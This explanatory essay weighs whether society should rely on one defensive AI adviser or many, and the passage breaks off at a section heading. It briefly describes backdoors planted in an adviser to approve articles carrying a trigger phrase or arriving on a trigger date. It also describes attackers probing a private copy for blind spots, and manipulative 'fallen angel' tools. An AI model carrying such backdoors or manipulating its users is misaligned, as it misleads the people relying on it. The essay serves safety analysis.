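# When a whole population relies on the same defensive AI: correlated failure and the case for diversity

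## What a defensive AI is, and how a population can fail together

A defensive AI helps people resist deception and manipulation. It checks claims, flags persuasive tricks or weighs arguments, including arguments that other AI systems wrote. Spam filters and fact-checking websites already do parts of this job, but a single large language model can now judge almost any text on almost any subject within seconds.

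Millions of people may come to use the same AI program, or several products that share one base model (the large trained model on which a company builds its products). This is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where a region that plants a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. The worry with AI is that one defect misleads everyone at the same time. Some people conclude that society should want many different systems. Others would prefer a few very good ones, or would put the effort into other kinds of checks.

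Suppose that a woman who lives beside a river has to vote on whether her town builds a flood barrier. A friend sends her an article that cites a university study and concludes that the barrier would make floods worse. She pastes the article into her adviser (the defensive AI that a user talks to, whatever model it runs on) and asks whether the argument holds up. The adviser splits the article into separate claims, retrieves the study and compares the two. It replies that the article's cost figures match the town's budget, but that the study found higher water only in simulations where the gates jammed, which its engineers considered rare. It adds that the phrase "experts agree" is based on one expert. She decides that the article was slanted and votes for the barrier.

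She never opened the study, since the adviser's purpose was to save her that work. But if the adviser had misread the simulations, she would have voted based on that misreading, and so would every neighbour who had asked the same adviser about the same article.

### The main proposed forms

The most detailed designs come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) sorts them into clusters. Two of these, tools that help a whole society work out what to trust and tools that help one person decide well, cover most of what a defensive AI would do. The designs describe possible products, though early prototypes of some exist.

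The society-wide tools in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) start from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which users write short corrections to posts. X displays a correction only if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots now write some of these notes, subject to the same human vote. Forethought would extend the scheme to the whole web. An AI system would draft each note, and a classifier would predict whether a broad consensus of readers would find it helpful. If so, the note could go live before a false claim had spread, and readers' ratings would then check the prediction. In Forethought's illustration, a card beside an article that blames data centres for a water crisis explains that agriculture contaminated the water.

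Notes deal with fairly gross errors, while rhetoric highlighting works sentence by sentence. The woman with the flood article was using something close to it. The software breaks a text into explicit and implied claims, retrieves the relevant passages from the sources it cites, and runs classifiers trained on particular faults: selective quotation, loaded language, hidden assumptions, and citations that don't support the sentences they are attached to. It then estimates how much each fault matters and underlines only the ones worth a reader's attention. Writers could run the same tool on their own drafts.

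Reliability tracking judges people and organisations instead of texts. The software compiles a public figure's past statements, samples claims from them and sorts these into factual claims, predictions and promises. It checks the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. A reader might learn, for example, that an executive is reliable about chip supply but overpromises on release dates. Scoring is hard where the facts are disputed. Forethought's best guess for those cases is to let users name the sources they trust, or to mark the matter as controversial. If users choose the sources, two users of the same adviser could get different ratings for the same politician.

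The personal adviser is the defensive AI most involved in its user's life. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a "guardian angel" that runs on top of a person's mail, chat, documents and phone. One set of classifiers looks for common legal, financial and interpersonal pitfalls, and another looks for signs that the user is tired or rushed. Depending on what they find, the system does nothing, shows a faint visual cue, asks a question, gives an explicit warning or, with the user's prior consent, alerts a trusted third party. A modest first version would be an email plugin that suggests a cooling-off period before the user sends an angry message. Forethought also warns of "fallen angels", closely related tools that constrain or manipulate their users' choices.

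Cost pushes several of these designs towards shared verdicts. Forethought estimates that assessing one post and drafting a note takes about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or roughly one to ten cents at late-2025 prices. Live highlighting for a single reader costs much more. At 30 pages an hour, 20 sentences a page and five model calls of 1,000 tokens for each sentence, an hour's reading uses three million tokens, which cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds. Cheaper models lower these figures, but judging a text once and showing the result to everyone who opens it will always cost less than judging it again for each reader. Thousands of people then see the same judgment, including any errors in it.

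The way defensive AIs are distributed could also lead many people to rely on the same one. Forethought expects that most people won't look for these tools, and suggests building them into platforms and browsers people already use, or selling a guardian angel to the kind of people who buy antivirus software. If the tools were built in, most users would get whichever adviser their platform had picked.

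### Why people may come to want one

One reason to expect demand for defensive AIs is that attackers could use AI to manipulate people. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, imagined a system that would let anyone enter a conclusion, even a moral one, and a target audience, and get back the most convincing arguments for it. Dai argued that once such systems exist, nobody can join a discussion, online or offline, without risking that somebody hijacks their values. A person in that world has reason to stop listening to arguments at all, or to let something trustworthy read them first.

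The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo opened *Persuasion Tools* (2020) with Dai's remark, then went through the forms that automated persuasion might take. Some extended existing practice, such as the audience analysis that advertisers and political campaigns do, or the feeds that select people's news. The new ones were chatbots that companies could retrain to promote a government or an ideology, and "coaches" that listen to a conversation and suggest to one party how to win over the other. He thought persuasion might outpace people's defences mainly because its progress is tied to big data and AI, which were both advancing rapidly. One of his more specific reasons was faster feedback. A human propagandist learns slowly from noisy results, whereas software with access to millions of conversations can find which sequence of moves works on which kind of person. He added that the tools need not be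 very strong to matter, since a coach that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would already be a big deal.

Overall, Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, improving defences and a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. He gave only a 5% chance that the problem would turn out to matter more than AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). In 2020 he had to imagine chatbots with millions of daily users. They are now ordinary, and researchers have since measured how far they shift opinions.

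In a reply to Kokotajlo, Dai could think of only two lasting ways for defences to improve. Either AI systems learn to filter out arguments that are persuasive but not correct, or people retreat into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs. Both leave the user dependent on a trusted AI.

There is a decent argument that the filter could work. An attacker who picks the most manipulative of many possible messages has to predict how each one will affect the reader, and an equally skilled defender can make the same prediction and warn the reader. But the defender sees only the message that arrives, not the other candidates that show the attacker it was an outlier. In a long conversation about ethics, where an honest friend might also say something moving, a filter may need many messages before it can tell sustained manipulation from a series of good arguments. The filter also has to be about as capable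 as the attacker's system, which gives people a reason to converge on whichever filter is strongest.

### The long reflection

Most deceptions do limited damage because people who fall for them find out and warn others. Writers on the far future worry about mistakes that nobody can reverse. They often discuss these in connection with the long reflection, a proposed period after the most dangerous years in which humanity deliberates at length before making irreversible choices about its future. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord are the idea's best-known proponents. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* gives examples of these choices, such as whether to grant rights to AI systems and how to divide the resources of the cosmos.

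People are unlikely to deliberate about such things without AI help, and the help could be very good. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that AI could help people picture the realistic consequences of a moral principle, forecast which ways of deliberating will go wrong, and understand which factual disagreements lie behind a moral one. But no event shows whether a moral judgment was right, as a flood shows whether a barrier worked. If most of humanity consults one adviser with a subtle fault in its moral reasoning, people may agree on a wrong answer and feel that they have deliberated carefully.

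Solving alignment in the narrow sense does not remove the problem. Beth Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, suggests that the larger danger may lie in worlds where developers have solved alignment but people still lack the philosophical competence to stop persuasive AI from damaging how they reflect. A commenter on the essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* guessed that more than half of all potential value would be lost because people deliberate badly, for instance by picking up bad ideas and then asking their AIs to lock them in. That figure isn't based on a model, but it shows how high some people think the stakes are and why they would give up a good deal to avoid a shared error.

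### Blind spots, backdoors and biases

A shared fault is a defect present in every copy of an adviser. How it arises affects who can exploit it and what a second adviser would add.

A blind spot is a kind of input that an adviser reliably misjudges without anyone having intended it. Suppose the flood adviser misreads charts with a logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the value by ten. It will then pass an article that hides its exaggeration in such a chart, no matter who asks. Honest authors will occasionally trigger this error by accident, but a dishonest author can search for it by running a thousand versions of an article through a private copy of the adviser and publishing the one that gets the best verdict. Kokotajlo thought AI systems were more exposed than people to this kind of attack because an attacker can steal a copy and experiment on it.

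A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model to appear only under conditions they choose. Somebody with access to the flood adviser's training might teach it to approve any article that contains a certain odd phrase. The adviser would handle all other articles normally, so ordinary use would not reveal the backdoor. The condition could just as easily be a date, such as the week of the vote.

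An adviser is biased if its answers consistently favour some conclusions for reasons other than the evidence. For example, an adviser whose developer also sells flood-control software might be slightly less critical of articles that favour barriers. Forethought proposes a "flip test", which gives the model two scenarios that are identical except for which organisation or ideology backs a position, and measures whether the verdicts differ. Bias need not be deliberate. Forethought notes that a company might train on something like its own profits without recognising how this affects the answers. Bias in moral reasoning could be even harder to detect. Participants in a Forethought podcast raised the possibility that developers would select against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans, and so lock in something mediocre. A flip test would not detect this, because the bias would favour whatever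 people already find normal.

Any of these faults can affect a single user, but a monoculture makes exploiting one more rewarding. Forethought observes that it could be much easier to influence many AI systems at once than many people or organisations. A campaigner who finds one logarithmic chart that gets past the shared AI can use it on a million users.

### The same average, a different spread

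Suppose that a deceptive campaign reaches a million people. Each of them relies on an adviser and follows its verdict, and each adviser has a 1% chance of letting the campaign through. (Real users are less obedient, but the simplification keeps the arithmetic clean.)

If each person's adviser has an independent 1-in-100 chance of failing, the campaign misleads about 10,000 of the million people on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 100. If everyone uses the same adviser, and it fails for everyone or for no one, the campaign has a 99% chance of misleading nobody and a 1% chance of misleading the entire million. The average is still 10,000, but the standard deviation is about 99,500, a thousand times larger.

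If people's errors are independent, each of a hundred such campaigns fools about 10,000 people. If everyone relies on the same adviser, and its errors are independent from one campaign to the next, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred campaigns fools everybody. That 63% chance is the main concern when people can make a choice only once.

Real populations lie somewhere between these extremes, and a standard formula covers the range. Let N be the number of people and p the chance that the campaign misleads any one of them. Let r be the pairwise correlation, which is 0 when one person's error carries no information about another's and 1 when any two people are always right or wrong together. Score each person 1 if the campaign misleads them and 0 if it does not. The variance of one score (the square of its standard deviation) is p(1−p). The covariance of two people's scores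 is r·p(1−p), and N people form N(N−1) ordered pairs. Adding the N variances and all the covariances gives:

Variance of the number misled = Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

With r = 0, the bracket equals 1 and the variance in the example is 9,900, whose square root is the "give or take 100" above. With r = 1, the variance is N²p(1−p), as in the case of the shared adviser. Even a small correlation greatly widens the spread, because the formula multiplies r by nearly a million. A correlation of 0.01 makes the bracket about 10,000 and the spread a hundred times wider, so the campaign misleads 10,000 people, give or take about 10,000. A researcher who compared a few dozen users would probably not detect a correlation this small.

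The same bracket yields the effective number, meaning how many fully independent units would give the same protection as the correlated ones in use:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N−1)r)

A million people whose errors correlate at 0.01 count as about 100 independent people. The same formula applies to advisers. Adding more of them soon helps very little, because the effective number approaches 1/r as N grows and never passes it. If advisers' errors correlate at 0.5, ten advisers count as 1.8 independent ones and a hundred count as 1.98.

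The effective number of advisers also depends on market share. When users divide equally among five independent advisers, the effective number is five. If one adviser has 80% of users and the others have 5% each, it falls to about 1.5, although the advisers are as independent as before. For independent advisers, the effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Counting the brands on offer can therefore overstate a society's protection, because the brands may make similar mistakes and because most people may use only one of them.

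The effective number matches only the variance. Two groups of advisers can have the same p and r but differ in how often they all fail at once, because r describes only pairs of advisers. Anyone worried about total failure has to examine that case directly.

### When correlation matters

Whether a wider spread is worse depends on how the harm grows with the number of people misled. An example is the comparison between five independent advisers, each with a fifth of the users, and one adviser shared by everyone, where every adviser fails 5% of the time on the kind of question at issue.

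In some cases, the total harm is just the sum of individual losses, and correlation doesn't change the expected total. If a scam costs each victim £500, the expected loss is 5% of users times £500 under either arrangement. An insurer or a government might still dislike correlated failure, since a million simultaneous victims could overwhelm the banks and courts that would normally help them. But the harm is then no longer a simple sum, because the millionth loss does more damage than the first.

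Votes behave differently, as does any collective decision that goes wrong only when most people are mistaken. If the five advisers serve equal shares of the population, at least three must fail together to mislead a majority. When failures are independent, the chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%, and including four or five failures raises the total to about 0.12%. A single shared adviser misleads the majority 5% of the time, about 43 times as often. This is the strongest arithmetic argument for diversity, but it depends on each adviser being right more often than wrong. If a question is so hard, or an attack so good, that each adviser fails 60% of the time, five independent advisers mislead a majority about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single adviser.

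In other cases a single breach is enough. Suppose an attacker needs to persuade only one laboratory to release a dangerous pathogen, and can approach laboratories that use each of the five advisers. The attacker succeeds if any adviser fails, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, compared with 5% if every laboratory uses the same one. Diversity more than quadruples the danger here because the attacker can try five different advisers instead of one.

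The table also includes an intermediate case. On half of all questions, a common cause (a single event or property that makes several systems fail together) determines the outcome for all five advisers, and on the other half they err independently. The pairwise correlation is then 0.5.

| | Five independent advisers | Five advisers, r = 0.5 | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of users misled | 5% | 5% | 5% |
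| Chance that most users are wrong together | 0.12% | 2.6% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one adviser fails | 23% | 14% | 5% |

At that correlation, the five advisers lose about half of their advantage in the vote and still leave the laboratories nearly three times as exposed as a single adviser would.

The long reflection could fall under either the second row or the third. If humanity settles its irreversible choices by something like a worldwide vote, the danger is a mistaken majority, and independent advisers would help a great deal. If one state or company can act alone, for instance by sending spacecraft to claim distant resources before the others finish deliberating, one misled group may be enough to lock in the outcome. Then more advisers would add to the risk, unless something other than advice can stop the group.

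## The case for many different advisers

People who want many different advisers are usually willing to accept some that are worse than the best one available, because a fault in one adviser then misleads only that adviser's users. Computer security researchers made the same argument about operating systems more than twenty years ago, and real failures since then can be used to test it.

### An old argument about Windows

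By one estimate, Microsoft Windows had a market share of more than 97% in 2003. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that this dominance made every network fragile. A worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) can normally fail when it reaches a different kind of machine. If nearly all machines are alike, an attack that works on one will work on the next, and the infection can spread faster than anyone can respond. They called this cascade failure and gave as examples Nimda and Slammer, two worms that had recently spread widely among Windows machines.

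The most useful distinction is between spare copies and variety. A hospital with two identical generators is fairly safe against random breakdowns, because both are unlikely to break in the same hour. Ten identical computers give no such protection against an attack that can reach all ten. Similarly, asking one adviser the same question ten times may catch an occasional slip, but it won't catch a mistake the adviser makes every time.

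Geer and colleagues also doubted that quick repairs would solve the problem. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw six months before Slammer exploited it. Many ordinary users didn't know how to install fixes, and the operators of critical systems didn't dare install them casually.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" proposed that no operating system should run more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government, and that Microsoft should publish its interfaces so that rival products could work with its own. Splitting the company in two would only have created two monopolies. 50% is also the largest share of a population that one adviser can have without a single fault being able to mislead a majority.

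In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Michael Gartenberg objected that any popular system attracts attackers, and recalled that Macintosh users had regular virus trouble in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was in double digits. He was probably right that variety does not reduce the number of attacks. But it does limit how many people each attack can reach, and an attacker who wants to reach everybody has to develop several attacks instead of one.

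Microsoft later adopted a form of diversity itself. According to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), the company announced in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code. Scrambling puts pieces of the system at different memory addresses on different machines, so an attack that relies on a fixed address fails on most of them. This creates variety within one product and takes little effort. Anything as easy probably wouldn't work for advisers. Scrambling removes the fixed addresses that the attack needs, but an adviser that misreads logarithmic charts will keep misreading them after any change that doesn't alter its training.

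The comparison with worms is also imperfect, because a false verdict does not copy itself from one adviser to another. Somebody has to repeat it, or another adviser has to retrieve it from the web and treat it as a source.

### When the protective software is the common cause

Software built to protect users can also fail for many of them at once, as it did in two well-documented incidents.

On the evening of 19 March 2004, a worm called Witty began attacking computers that ran firewalls made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). A firewall has to read incoming traffic to judge it, and Witty got in through the ISS component that inspected messages from the chat service ICQ for attacks. The component had a buffer overflow flaw, so an oversized message could spill out of the memory reserved for it and let the sender take control of the machine.

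In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) reconstructed the outbreak by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses, which received about one in every 256 of the messages the worm sent to random addresses. Each infected machine sent 20,000 copies, overwrote a random part of its own hard disk, and repeated this until somebody restarted it or it crashed for good. About 12,000 computers were vulnerable, and Witty infected most of them within 45 minutes. After twelve hours, half of the infected machines had stopped sending copies, which Shannon and Moore thought was mainly because the worm had wrecked them.

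The victims had been careful enough to run a firewall, and the flaw and a fixed version of the software had been public for only a day.

The Witty worm both supports and complicates the case for diversity. It attacked software from ISS, a niche supplier, and Shannon and Moore concluded that a flaw in any "minimally popular" program was enough for an automated attack. A small adviser's users are therefore not safe just because the adviser is small. However, ISS's small market share did cap the damage. Slammer, which attacked more common software, infected between 75,000 and 100,000 machines.

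The other incident involved no attacker. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends its customers small files that describe new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new type of file that had 21 fields, while the code that read it supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for months because every test file and early release had a wildcard in the last field, which told the software to accept anything there. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a file that required a specific value in that field. When the software tried to read the missing 21st value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

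CrowdStrike had a separate program that checked such files before release. But that program was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values, so it passed the file. A second check is much less useful if it rests on the same mistaken assumption as the first.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was still broad, because many of CrowdStrike's customers were large organisations that ran critical services. Market share can therefore understate the risk. An adviser used by 1% of the public could do serious damage if that 1% included most judges or most newspaper editors.

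After the outage, CrowdStrike began to release such files in stages and let customers decide when to accept them. Staged release is also a kind of diversity, since different customers run different versions for a while. It works well for crashes because everyone notices them. But a wrong verdict on an article looks much like a correct one, so the first group of users might pass it on without complaint.

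### When a better algorithm makes two firms worse off

The security argument is about rare disasters, but Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan found a reason to worry about monoculture even without a failure or an attack. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), they modelled two firms that hire from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human reviewer or with an algorithm that is more accurate than either reviewer. The reviewers make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

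"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms hiring from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human reviewers or with an algorithm available to both. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the reviewers and that each firm does better to use, whatever the other firm does. But when both firms use it, their hires are worse in total than if both had relied on their own reviewers.

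An invented example shows how this can happen. Three applicants are worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Each reviewer ranks them correctly half the time and otherwise puts the best applicant last. The algorithm makes the same mistake only 30% of the time.

| | Firm A's expected hire | Firm B's expected hire | Total | Chance that neither hires the best applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
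| Both use their own reviewers | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9.5 | 25% |
| Only A uses the algorithm | 6.05 | 4.45 | 10.5 | 15% |
| Both use the algorithm | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 30% |

Firm A gains by switching to the algorithm. Firm B then gains a little by switching too, from 4.45 to 4.5, but both firms end up below the 4.75 they started with. When the firms use separate reviewers, the best applicant goes unhired only if both reviewers overlook her, which happens a quarter of the time, whereas when both use the algorithm, she goes unhired whenever it overlooks her.

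This trap occurs only when the algorithm is right between about 69% and 75% of the time. Below that range, firm B would keep its reviewer. Above it, the firms would do better sharing the algorithm than they did with two reviewers. At any accuracy short of perfect, the total is highest when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a reviewer, but above about 69%, firm B has no reason to keep its reviewer.

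Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result assumes three conditions. The first, which few would dispute, is that more accurate rankings are better. The second is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, a firm's first choice is on average better than its second. The third is that a firm that picks second does better when the rival that picked first is less accurate. They showed that the conditions hold for the Mallows model, a standard way of generating random rankings in which rankings further from the true order are less likely.

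Advice differs from hiring because two readers can believe the same true statement, while two firms cannot hire the same person. If one reader switches to a more accurate adviser, her neighbours lose nothing and the town's average accuracy rises. The trap in hiring therefore does not arise for readers who keep their conclusions to themselves.

Readers who talk to each other can be better protected by several weaker advisers than by one stronger one. Suppose several neighbours read the same misleading article about a flood barrier, and anyone who spots the error warns the others. If they all share an adviser that is right 70% of the time, the group has a 70% chance of being warned, however many neighbours there are. With two advisers that are each right only half the time and err independently, the chance is 75%, and with ten it is 99.9%. Yet each neighbour, choosing alone, would pick the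 70% adviser. This calculation favours diversity because it assumes that neighbours who got the wrong verdict will recognise the right one when they hear it, and that advisers err independently, when real models often make the same mistakes.

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found some benefits of monoculture in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), which models a large market where applicants also have preferences among firms. If every firm uses the same algorithm, an applicant with a high score gets offers from all of them and can choose their favourite. If firms judge independently, the same applicant gets offers from only some firms, which may not include their favourite. Monoculture therefore gives more applicants their first choice. It also reduces the advantage of those able to send out many applications, since every firm evaluates them the same way. Individual applicants can still be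 worse off, depending on how good they are and how much they dislike risk.

Defenders of diversity can use the same model to reply that the objection is weaker for advisers than it looks. Peng and Garg found that, as long as extreme errors are rare, monoculture leads firms to hire worse applicants, because no second firm judges differently and hires the person whom the first firm underrated. That loss of accuracy has an equivalent in advice, but the benefit to applicants does not, because it comes from being able to choose among offers.

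Shared screening already happens in hiring. In 2026 Bommasani and colleagues examined about four million job applications that a single vendor had screened. In such data, monoculture shows up as applicants whom every employer rejects. If four employers each reject half of their applicants independently, about 6% of people who apply to all four are rejected by all of them. If the four share one score and one cut-off, the figure is 50%. But employers seldom find out how good a rejected applicant would have been, so a run of rejections in hiring records could reflect one repeated mistake or several sound judgments.

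### Simulated scientists and retrained models

Two recent studies followed communities over many rounds, so that early uniformity could affect what people or models learned later.

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated 100 research teams working on the same difficult problem. A team's strategy is a list of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to use a certain animal for testing a drug. Each choice earns a score that depends on the choice itself and, in the main runs, on nine others. A strategy's quality is the average of the 20 scores. Because the choices interact, a team can get stuck with a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a much better one exists.

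In every round, a team has a 10% chance of copying the most successful team it is connected to. Otherwise it either asks an AI system or tries changing one choice within its own expertise. The AI system covers ten of the 20 choices and gives every team the same answer, which is what the best-performing team is currently doing on those ten. Teams adopt a change only if it improves their results.

Across 1,000 runs for each setting, the outcome depended mainly on how separable the system's ten choices were from the other ten. When at least 80% of the dependencies stayed within each half, moderate use of AI led to better final strategies than no AI. At 70% or below, the benefit was negligible at best, and heavy use did harm. The variety of strategies in the community fell by about 25% on average.

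Teams with AI usually improved faster at first, but for teams with expertise in 15 of the 20 choices, the early gain often turned into a loss because everyone had settled on a decent strategy before anyone found a better one. Teams with expertise in only five choices kept a small gain. On this evidence, a shared adviser is most useful to people who know little, and does more harm in communities that could have found better answers themselves.

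Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, the system drew its answer at random from the top tenth of teams, which helped only when the problem separated cleanly into halves. In the second, the system found the single change that would most improve the team that was asking. This helped across a wide range of problems, and at low rates of use it kept as much variety as there was without AI, or slightly more.

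With personalisation, a single system produced diversity by giving different people different advice, which counts against the view that diversity requires many providers. But the simulated system had access to the true score of every change it considered, so it had no blind spot for its users to share. A less reliable version that sometimes suggested a random change did only slightly worse, but random errors do not push everyone in the same direction. Bad advice also does little harm in the simulation, because teams recognise it immediately and lose only one round. Outside the simulation, people often consult an adviser because they cannot judge the matter themselves. Fazelpour and colleagues expect unsuitable advice to do far more harm in real science.

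Advisers may also get worse together by learning from one another. When developers retrain a model on text it wrote, its errors accumulate and it loses information about the original data, which researchers call model collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) asked whether several models would resist this better than one.

The researchers took 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and split a fixed collection of Wikipedia text equally among them. After training, each copy wrote continuations of its share of the text. The researchers pooled and shuffled everything the copies had written, divided it equally among them again, and retrained each copy on its new portion. They ran ten rounds of this and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text held out from training.

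A single model trained on everything was best at the start, but kept the best running average for only two or three rounds, depending on the model family. After that it got worse quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best. The group of 16 began badly, since each model had so little data, but improved as the rounds went on. With larger models of about 350 million parameters, the best number of models after ten rounds rose from four to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the gaps between the groups but hardly changed how the best number of models grew over time.

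Even the larger model was tiny next to the models behind today's advisers, and nobody knows how often commercial models will in effect go through such a round. Part of the effect may also have little to do with diversity. Splitting the data gives each model less to train on, and once the pooled text has become bad, less training does less damage. Hodel and West accept this as part of the explanation. They think the other part is that models can still learn from each other's text when they can learn nothing from their own. Their further tests suggest that sample size alone cannot explain the results.

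Both studies fit the idea that the benefits of uniformity appear before its harms. A company that compares products over a few months would see mostly the benefits.

### Who controls the advisers

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, sees concentrated power, more than correlated mistakes, as the main danger. His *two ai futures to choose from* contrasts a "Singleton" world with a "Plural" one. In a Singleton world, safety depends on one extremely powerful AI system being well designed and on whoever built it first being trustworthy. In a Plural world, almost everyone has access to capable AI, and safety comes from people and systems being able to check each other.

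Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, connects this view to his family's history. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and his father learned how much the government had lied only after moving to America, where he could read uncensored books. Similarly, if a state controls the only adviser that people use, they may have no way to discover that it misleads them, and making it more technically reliable would not help.

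He argues that several competing companies are much better than one laboratory, and that open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) further reduce the risk of monopoly. He wants developers "to use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs", and he thinks broad access helps the people who defend hospitals or power grids find their own weak points before attackers do. He also believes users can switch easily because language models lack the network effects that kept people on Windows. That seems right for a chatbot that answers isolated questions, but it is less clear for a guardian angel that draws on years of its owner's messages and habits.

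The most serious objection is that spreading capable AI widely also gives it to people who want to deceive others or build weapons, and some of the harm may be irreversible. Naam replies that every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed remedies risk totalitarian control. He says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that a single AI model could pose a material risk of human extinction. Many of his opponents believe this is already likely enough to plan for, so much of the disagreement is about how dangerous individual models are.

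A narrower version of the misuse objection applies to advisers. Publishing an adviser's weights lets any dishonest author search a private copy for blind spots. Using many different advisers partly helps, since an article tuned to fool one may not fool the others. How much it helps depends on how different the advisers are.

### Why one model playing several critics is not enough

Philosophers of science have long studied why groups of people with different methods sometimes succeed where a single expert fails. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, apply this work to AI. They think deep discoveries will come from groups of AI systems that reason differently, and that the industry is wrong to focus on building the single best model.

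One of their examples is the cause of stomach ulcers. For decades researchers were divided between excess acid and bacterial infection. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and work on that hypothesis almost stopped. A few dissenters continued, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published the evidence that led to the correct answer, bacterial infection. If everyone had responded to the 1954 study in the same way, millions of people might have gone on suffering from a treatable disease. Singer and Garzino Demo argue that a community of different AI systems would similarly keep more hypotheses under investigation, and that some systems could be cautious while others took risks. Such diversity causes friction and slows coordination in human groups, but Singer and Garzino Demo expect the drawback for AI systems to be mostly extra computing time.

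Singer and Garzino Demo argue that even a strong model can't replace several different models by arguing the opposite side, or by playing an economist and then a political theorist, because every role relies on the same training data. If the data contained nothing about a certain chemical interaction, the model will miss it when it answers and will probably miss it again when it criticises its answer. They make a similar point about "mixture of experts" models, which send different pieces of text through different parts of one network. Developers train all the parts together towards one goal, so the parts tend to share blind spots.

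Their own proposals are not entirely consistent with this. They list three ways to make AI systems diverse: adding randomness to a model's answers, giving copies different roles, and building models with different data or architectures. They say roles can provide the benefits of diverse perspectives without a second underlying model. That may be true for generating ideas, where an unusual suggestion is useful wherever it comes from. But when the goal is protection against a shared fault, their argument about internal critics applies to roles too. Only separately built models offer much independence, and they are by far the most expensive to produce.

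The analogy with science has another weakness when applied to advice. The philosophers' models generally assume that people can recognise a better solution once someone finds it, and in the ulcer case doctors could eventually check whether antibiotics cured patients. A voter whose five advisers disagree about a flood barrier has no such test before the vote, and for moral questions there may never be one. Unlike a single mistaken adviser, advisers who disagree would at least alert people that something might be wrong, but people would still have to work out which one to believe.

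## The case for a few large providers

Five advisers that disagree are little help to a voter who can't tell which one is right. Some people would rather put the money and talent behind those five into one to three advisers that are very hard to fool. Most of their reasons are about work that gets cheaper or easier per user as an adviser grows.

### What size pays for

Testing an adviser costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a request to EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, for a harder version of a hacking test. Models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. These sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty of them would cost at least $2.5 million, which is $2,500 per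 user for a product with a thousand users and a quarter of a cent per user for one with a billion.

A good test for advisers needs material such as manipulative articles that no developer has trained on and no attacker has seen. Skilled people have to write them, and each one loses its value once it leaks.

Security also has high fixed costs. The provider has to keep attackers from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites a scale of five security levels from the research institute RAND. When he wrote the paper in September 2024, no AI company had reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, let alone the top levels, which are meant to stop capable states. A provider with a few thousand customers is very unlikely to succeed where the richest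 companies in the industry fell short.

It's less clear that one provider would be safer than three. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having one project to build very advanced AI with having several. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. But it would also attract stronger attacks, perhaps earlier, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several separate projects would have had in total. Forethought could not tell which effect would be larger.

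Some people argue for fewer providers because several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. This is a good argument for models that would be dangerous in any thief's hands. But a stolen adviser mainly endangers its own users, so one careless provider need not expose other providers' users unless their advisers share blind spots.

The large advisers would not have to be enormously better to make up for their small number. In a vote, three independent advisers with equal shares of the public, each failing 2% of the time, protect people about as well as five that each fail 5% of the time. The three do much better where an attacker needs to fool only one laboratory, because the chance that at least one adviser fails is 6% with the three and 23% with the five. This assumes that a large provider can use its extra money to reduce errors, and that the three providers don't all make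 the same ones.

### What computer security experts replied

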